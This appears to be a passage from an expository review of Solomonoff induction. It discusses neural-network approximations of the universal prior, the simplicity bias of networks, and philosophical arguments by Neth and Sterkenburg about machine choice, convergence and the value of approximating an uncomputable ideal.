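Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it on sequences of 256 bits. The researchers could calculate the right answer here, so the match is good evidence that a network can learn to average over a large class of hypotheses. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs still predicted well but the transformers failed. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the largest transformer did best at the length used in training but again failed on longer sequences.

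M's predictions for the program outputs can't be computed, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a bound. M's total penalty on a sequence, in bits, is at most the length of any program that prints it. They shortened each program by removing instructions that had no effect, then used its length as the bound. Every kind of network did better than the bound. They consider this notable because the networks aren't given the program that produced the data, but M isn't given it either. M's own penalty may also be far below the bound, which they describe as loose, so the comparison doesn't show how close the networks came to M.

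The networks also made larger errors on the outputs of longer programs, as M's error bound suggests. Transformers trained only on program outputs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs improved most on the context-tree data.

The paper also proves that the sampled frequencies converge to the normalised prior as the number of samples and the limits on program length, running time and output length grow without bound. A network converges too only if it can represent those frequencies and training finds the right settings. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and say that, given them, the conclusion follows "tautologically". No single network can satisfy them in the limit, because a network is a computable predictor and the normalised prior is not computable. The result applies to a series of ever larger networks with ever more training, and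 the researchers say they can't guarantee that their actual networks are universal.

After training, a network makes its first prediction in a single pass, with no search. But it has no bound on its distance from M, and no guarantee for programs beyond the cut-offs or too rare to appear in the training data. A program with probability 2^(−40), for example, has about one chance in 17,000 of appearing among 64 million samples. The network may still predict its output well by generalising from similar programs, but the theorem doesn't imply this.

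### Imperfect training

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a later review by several of the same researchers, treats training a network to predict as a way of learning to compress. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (October 2026), the review names imperfect training as an important open problem.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* is a first attempt at this problem. In the worst case, a predictor with a tiny average divergence η makes enormous errors on rare sources, as noted in the discussion of stopping rules. But the paper also proves that if we draw a source at random with the same weights as in training, the predictor's expected total squared error exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η × ln 2, over any number of predictions.

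Between these extremes, the bound depends on how much of the training data resembles the task. If η is 1 bit, the average extra error over all sources is at most 0.69. For a family of sources that makes up 1 per cent of the training distribution, the bound rises to about 110. If half of the training data came from that family, and training still reached a divergence of 1 bit, the bound would fall to about 4. This is a reason to add real data to the outputs of random programs, which rarely contain the patterns that people care about.

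Approximation also makes the choice of reference machine more important. For M, changing the machine adds only a constant to the error bound, proportional to c, the number of bits needed to translate programs between the two machines. For an approximate predictor trained with one machine and tested with the other, the bound also includes a term of order 4^c × η, where η is the training error. At c = 10, the factor 4^c is about a million.

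Experiments with real data also suggest that what a network was trained on matters a great deal. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers could learn to compress several kinds of data well, but that this skill generally transferred poorly to kinds of data missing from their training. They contrast this with the better transfer of large foundation models.

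### The simplicity bias of neural networks

A neural network may favour simple patterns before any training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compute Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer to each combination of yes-or-no inputs. A function of seven inputs is a table of 128 answers, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. A table picked at random, with all tables equally likely, would almost certainly have no visible pattern.

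Choosing a network's parameters at random gives a very different distribution. As Sterkenburg describes the finding, the probability of a function f is close to 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is a complexity measure based on how well a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which exploits repeated phrases, can shorten the table. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and this bias toward simple functions cancels the growth. Mingard and colleagues used the distribution as a prior and accurately predicted which functions networks would learn in ordinary training. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, because the networks allow every function in principle but are exponentially biased toward simple ones.

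Drawing a function from this prior takes only one random choice of parameters. A network that can represent every table rules out none of them, but functions that are complex for that network get so little probability that learning them will take a lot of data.

Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating this prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. He argues that the match with one particular kind of compression identifies one particular bias, of the sort every computable learning method must have. He thinks the useful next step is to ask which kinds of data suit that bias. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that a language model can compress text very well without giving each program p a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so good compression alone is weak evidence that it approximates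 Solomonoff induction.

The binary digits of π show how far the two kinds of simplicity can differ. A program of perhaps a thousand bits can print a million of these digits, so M gives them a probability of at least about 2^(−1,000). A Lempel–Ziv compressor finds no useful repetitions in them, so a prior based on its output would give them a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000). Sterkenburg notes that Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures. This makes it less likely that the match depends on a lucky choice of compressor, but every computable measure greatly overestimates the complexity of some strings with short programs.

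## Whether an ideal that can only be approximated can guide anyone

Solomonoff knew that nobody could run his predictor exactly, but he did not think this mattered in practice. In *Algorithmic Probability* (2009), he describes the incomputability as "of a very benign kind". He argues that approximations are enough for prediction, and that a forecaster rarely needs to know how close they are to the exact values. It does need an estimate of its future errors, a way to search for good models and a quick way to compare them.

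Solomonoff compares models by adding the length of each model's program in bits to its base-2 logarithmic score on the data. Suppose the data are 1,000 bits, of which 700 are zeros. If a fair-coin model takes 10 bits to describe, its total is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. A model that gives a 0 a probability of 0.7 might take 30 bits, but it scores 881, so its total is 911. This lower total gives it 2⁹⁹ times the weight of the fair-coin model in the mixture. The forecaster spends the available time collecting models with as much combined weight as possible. It can estimate its future errors by testing the models on data it kept out of the search.

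In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff uses the name Resource Bounded Probability for a series of ever stronger approximations. A 1997 abstract calls it a general solution to the problem of practical induction and says the only argument that counts is whether it gives good probabilities for future events.

These methods are sensible, but a forecaster could use all of them without thinking about M. Tests on past data also can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet. For Solomonoff, M adds the assurance that a forecaster who searches through all programs will, with enough time, get its errors as low as possible, whereas one who keeps to a computable class of models may have excluded the best model from the outset. In this sense he considers incomputability desirable. But the assurance depends on unlimited search time, and a forecaster who uses a computable rule to decide when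 to answer is following a computable predictor, which also excludes something.

Sterkenburg compares Solomonoff's "gold standard" with *ideal epistemology*, citing a 2021 article by the philosopher Jennifer Carr. Ideal epistemology is the search for standards of rationality that limited reasoners could approach but not meet. Logical consistency is an example. Nobody can check all their beliefs against one another, but anyone who finds two that conflict knows to give up at least one. In the same way, M would describe how a reasoner with unlimited computing power predicts, and everyone else should come as close as they can. The comparison is imperfect because a forecaster who doesn't know M's values usually can't recognise a departure from M the way people recognise a contradiction.

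### Adopting an uncomputable prior

Neth considers a forecaster who claims to have adopted M itself and to use computable approximations only to calculate and report M's probabilities. He doubts this is possible, because it seems plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. He leaves open what makes it true that an agent has one prior rather than another.

On one account, an agent's prior consists of the probabilities that explain the bets it would make. A computer that runs the dovetailing procedure and stops by a computable rule makes the same bets as a computable predictor. Since M is uncomputable, it is not the computer's prior on this account.

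On another account, adopting M is a commitment. The forecaster can state M's definition and treats each report as an estimate that more computing could correct. People use 3.14159 for π in much the same way, except that they know how large the error is. A forecaster can adopt M in this sense, but doing so doesn't change its forecasts. Two forecasters who run the same procedure and stop at the same round make the same predictions, even if only one is committed to M. The commitment makes a difference when they get a faster computer, because the forecaster committed to M has a reason to continue the procedure, while the other may switch to something else. M could therefore guide how a forecaster revises its methods, if it is clear which M to aim at and which revisions bring the forecaster closer to it.

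### Which Solomonoff prior to aim at

Every universal machine has its own Solomonoff prior. Neth illustrates the choice of machine with two short programs in Python. One prints zeros forever. The other prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and it is longer because it has to count to ten. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has more weight, so the prediction favours another zero.

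On a different machine the lengths may be the other way round. Imagine a language with one basic instruction that prints a 0 in each of the first ten places and a 1 in every later place, and another instruction that does the opposite. Printing ten zeros and then ones now takes a single instruction. To print zeros for ever, a program has to count to ten and then change instructions. With invented lengths, and ignoring all other programs, the two machines give these odds after ten zeros:

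| Machine | Zeros for ever | Ten zeros, then ones | Odds for the next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 bits | 60 bits | 2⁴⁰ to 1 for a 0 |
| Unusual | 60 bits | 20 bits | 2⁴⁰ to 1 for a 1 |

Neth calls the unusual kind of machine "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. We find "green" simpler because our language has a word for it, but in a language with "grue" as a basic word, "green" would need the longer definition.

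Solomonoff long considered the dependence on the choice of machine a serious flaw, and he looked for an objective choice. When he thought he had found one, he realised he had no use for it, because choosing the machine lets a forecaster include what it knows before the data arrive. He compares two doctors, one who diagnoses strictly by the book and one who also draws on experience with patients. He writes that as a lawyer he might prefer to defend the first, but as a patient he would prefer the second. In a 2003 abstract, he adds that good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each field of problems. This view of priors is reasonable, but it means giving up the hope that M could supply a prior to people who don't know which one to choose.

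### Convergence with more data

Other defenders keep that hope, arguing that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. For any two machines, each prior gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. If the fraction is 2^(−40), the two probabilities can differ by an average factor of at most 16 per bit over the first ten bits, and at most 1.03 per bit over the first thousand. On an endless run of zeros, a forecaster makes at most 83 wrong bets with the unusual machine and at most 27 with the ordinary one, by the bound given earlier. If the data come from a computable source, both priors' predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and therefore to each other.

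Neth derives the agreement from a more general theorem on the *merging of opinions*, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. A prior p is *absolutely continuous* with respect to a prior q if every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under q. If this holds, and both priors give every finite string a positive probability, then p gives probability 1 to the two priors merging as they are updated on the same data. They merge if the largest difference between their probabilities for any event, including events about the whole infinite future, shrinks to zero.

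Neth concludes that all Solomonoff priors *almost surely* come to agree, meaning that they do so with probability 1 but there may be exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for each pair of these priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree. Such sequences must be uncomputable, because both priors learn every computable one. Bayesian convergence theorems generally hold only almost surely, so Neth doesn't count this limitation against Solomonoff's theory in particular.

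Convergence also doesn't help when the amount of data is fixed. Sterkenburg points out that, for any given sequence, one can choose two machines whose Solomonoff priors assign it probabilities in any ratio. After any finite number of green emeralds, some machine's prior still favours blue for the next one. Neth acknowledges this worry but grants, for the sake of argument, that agreement in the long run gives the priors a desirable kind of objectivity.

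### Why approximations need not converge

Defenders answer the worry about machines by appealing to convergence, and the worry about uncomputability by appealing to approximations. Neth argues that they can't give both answers together:

1. A usable approximation to M is a computable probability measure. It has to be computable so that someone can use it, and a measure so that it avoids sure losses in betting and needless inaccuracy.
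2. Every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, by Putnam's diagonal argument.
3. Two approximations may rule out different sequences in this way, and one may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out.
4. They then fail to be absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so the theorem no longer guarantees that they will come to agree.

Defenders who insist on convergence therefore need the exact priors, which nobody can compute. If they settle for approximations, their initial choices, including the machine and the method of approximation, may affect the predictions forever. Two methods can lead to different measures even on the same machine.

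Neth strengthens the fourth step with a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If p is not absolutely continuous with respect to q, then p gives positive probability to *polarisation*, in which the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities tends to 1 as both are updated on the same data.

In an example from Neth, the uniform measure treats every bit as a fair coin toss. It gives probability zero to the sequence of all zeros, which is its diagonal sequence if we write a 0 whenever the probabilities are equal. Another computable prior can be certain of that sequence, but it then gives probability zero to every string that contains a 1, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it. A mixture avoids this difficulty. Let q be the fair coin, let p give weight ½ to the fair coin and ½ to all zeros, and suppose that only zeros arrive.

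| Zeros seen | q's probability of another 0 | p's probability of another 0 | Largest difference for any event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

The two priors differ most on the event that every bit is a 0, whose probability remains zero under q but approaches 1 under p. At the start, p gives polarisation a probability of ½, the weight of the all-zeros hypothesis. The prior q gives it a probability of zero, because under q a 1 is certain to appear eventually, after which the two priors agree exactly.

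The theorem alone doesn't show that two forecasters will go on making different predictions, because they can be polarised in this sense even as their predictions for the next bit converge. Suppose one believes the coin is fair and the other believes the nth bit is a 1 with probability ½ + 1/(4√n). The second forecaster's probability of a 1 is 0.75 for the first bit, 0.525 for the hundredth and 0.5025 for the ten-thousandth, so it approaches the first forecaster's ½. But over an infinite run, the small differences add up to enough evidence to tell the two hypotheses apart with certainty, so the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event is 1 at every stage.

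The diagonal sequences do show this. If one approximation gives positive probability to another's diagonal sequence, it will learn to predict that sequence, while the other never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Lasting disagreement also occurs between practical methods. Neth cites Veness and colleagues' work with context trees as a concrete approximation to Solomonoff prediction. On the earlier example, which repeats 30 zeros followed by a 1, context tree weighting learns to predict the 1 with a depth of 30 but never does with a depth of 20, however much data it gets.

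### Agreeing on what is impossible

One solution is to accept only approximations that give probability zero to exactly the same events. Any two of them would then almost surely come to agree. For instance, forecasters could fix a list of computable hypotheses that a program can produce, and accept every computable mixture that gives each hypothesis on the list a positive weight. An event has positive probability under such a mixture if and only if it has positive probability under at least one hypothesis, so the forecasters can choose very different weights and still give probability zero to the same events.

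Neth answers that all the acceptable priors would then exclude some computable sequence in advance. One mixture's diagonal sequence has probability zero under that mixture, so it has probability zero under every hypothesis on the list, and hence under every other mixture. The forecasters would be making a substantive assumption about the world, whereas Solomonoff's theory was meant to assume nothing beyond computability.

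This answer defeats the claim to universality, but the loss is smaller than it may seem, because every computable prior excludes some computable sequence, whether or not it agrees with any other prior. The restriction only ensures that the forecasters all exclude the same sequences, and it lets them disagree about weights. This works well for people who already agree about which hypotheses to take seriously, but it doesn't help those who disagree about that, who most need a universal prior.

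Neth thinks subjective Bayesians, for whom a prior expresses personal beliefs, need not worry about his argument, since they never expected everyone to agree. Solomonoff's example of the two doctors puts him close to their position. The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single prior to be both objective and usable.

### Whether the advice selects anything

A forecaster who doesn't mind disagreeing with others could still try to approximate M. But Sterkenburg raises the more basic objection that any computable predictor already counts as an approximation of M, given a suitable choice of universal machine and finite limits.

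A machine could, for example, begin by reading one bit. If the bit is a 0, it uses the rest of its input to generate data with the probabilities given by Laplace's rule, which never learns the alternating sequence 101010…. If the bit is a 1, it waits 2¹⁰⁰ steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. This machine is universal, and its exact prior learns every computable pattern. Each program needs just one bit more than on the ordinary machine, which adds about 0.35 to the bound on the total squared error. But under any time limit below 2¹⁰⁰ steps, only programs that begin with a 0 print anything, so the normalised cut-off prior is Laplace's rule, apart from rounding. At a trillion steps a second, the wait lasts about 40 billion years.

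Sterkenburg uses this objection against the claim that machine learning research is moving towards Solomonoff's ideal. Whatever methods researchers had developed, one could describe them as approximations to some Solomonoff prior, so the description is empty. He relates this to the complaint that one can reconstruct any conclusion after the fact as the result of a Bayesian inference.

Advice about what to do next is different, because an adviser can name the machine before anyone chooses a method. Sterkenburg objects that the theory provides no reason to name one machine over another. It supports all the Solomonoff priors equally, because each is reliable for every computable source, and no computable approximation has that reliability. An argument for a particular machine is an argument for a particular bias, and one could make it without mentioning M. He thinks little remains beyond the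 advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and asks whether that advice needed so much mathematics.

Sterkenburg argues that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and therefore favours what is simple by that measure. So if a defender adds that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, every predictor already follows that advice unless the defender also specifies the measure.

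### What approximations can offer

Suppose the forecaster chooses the machine first and then raises the limits on program length and running time. Sterkenburg grants that larger limits then give better approximations in a clear sense. One kind of improvement is certain at every stage. Raising a limit can add programs that print the data but can't remove any, so the cut-off prior's value for the data never falls. If the forecaster predicts with the unnormalised ratios, this value determines its total logarithmic score, so using larger limits throughout gives a score at least as good on any data.

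In the earlier example, 300 of 1,024 runs print a 0 first and 200 print a 1 first. Suppose a longer time limit raises these numbers to 320 and 260. The unnormalised probability of a 0 rises from 0.29 to 0.31, and that of a 1 from 0.20 to 0.25, so the score improves whichever bit comes next. But the normalised probability of a 0 falls from 0.60 to 0.55, so if a 0 comes next, the shorter limit gave the better normalised forecast. Under the guarantee, undecided probability counts as a failure to predict, and some of the improvement comes from having less of it.

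Fixing the machine therefore makes the advice to approximate M more definite, but it doesn't help anyone choose the machine. On the machine that waits for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, larger limits bring almost no improvement in the time any forecaster has.

Guarantees for finite amounts of data are a better answer to the lack of convergence. A forecaster who can't decide between two computable approximations can average them with equal weights. By the earlier bound for mixtures, the average's total base-2 logarithmic score is at most one point worse than that of the better approximation, on any sequence and after any number of bits. With a thousand approximations, it is at most ten points worse than the best. The forecaster no longer needs the approximations to agree eventually, but the average must include them all, and it still has its own diagonal sequence.

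The same reasoning limits how much a forecaster can lose by including more hypotheses. If it moves a tenth of the weight from its old predictor to a set of new hypotheses, its total score can get worse by at most 0.15 points, however long the data. If one of the new hypotheses has a weight of 1/1,000 and predicts far better, the forecaster's score will be at most ten points worse than that hypothesis's score. The only other drawback is the extra computation.

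This is more precise than the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, so it partly answers Sterkenburg's question about the mathematics. But the bounds hold for every mixture. As Sterkenburg notes, researchers study this approach more broadly as prediction with expert advice, which needs neither a universal machine nor an uncomputable prior.

M itself is most useful in theory, as a limit on what any forecaster could achieve. No computable predictor can beat M's total logarithmic score by more than a constant that depends on the predictor. Theorists can therefore ask how much data a problem would require with unlimited computation, and consider separately how much computation it would take. For the pseudorandom generator described earlier, they can separate the small amount of data that M needs from the computation needed to find the seed.

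With real data, comparing a predictor with M can sometimes prove that the predictor's errors were avoidable, but it generally can't prove that they were unavoidable. If someone finds a short program for the data, M would have predicted them well, so any predictor that did badly fell far short of the limit. For example, a predictor based on a Lempel–Ziv compressor does badly on the digits of π, which a short program can generate. If nobody has found a short program, there may be none, or the search may not have gone far enough, and no general method can determine which.
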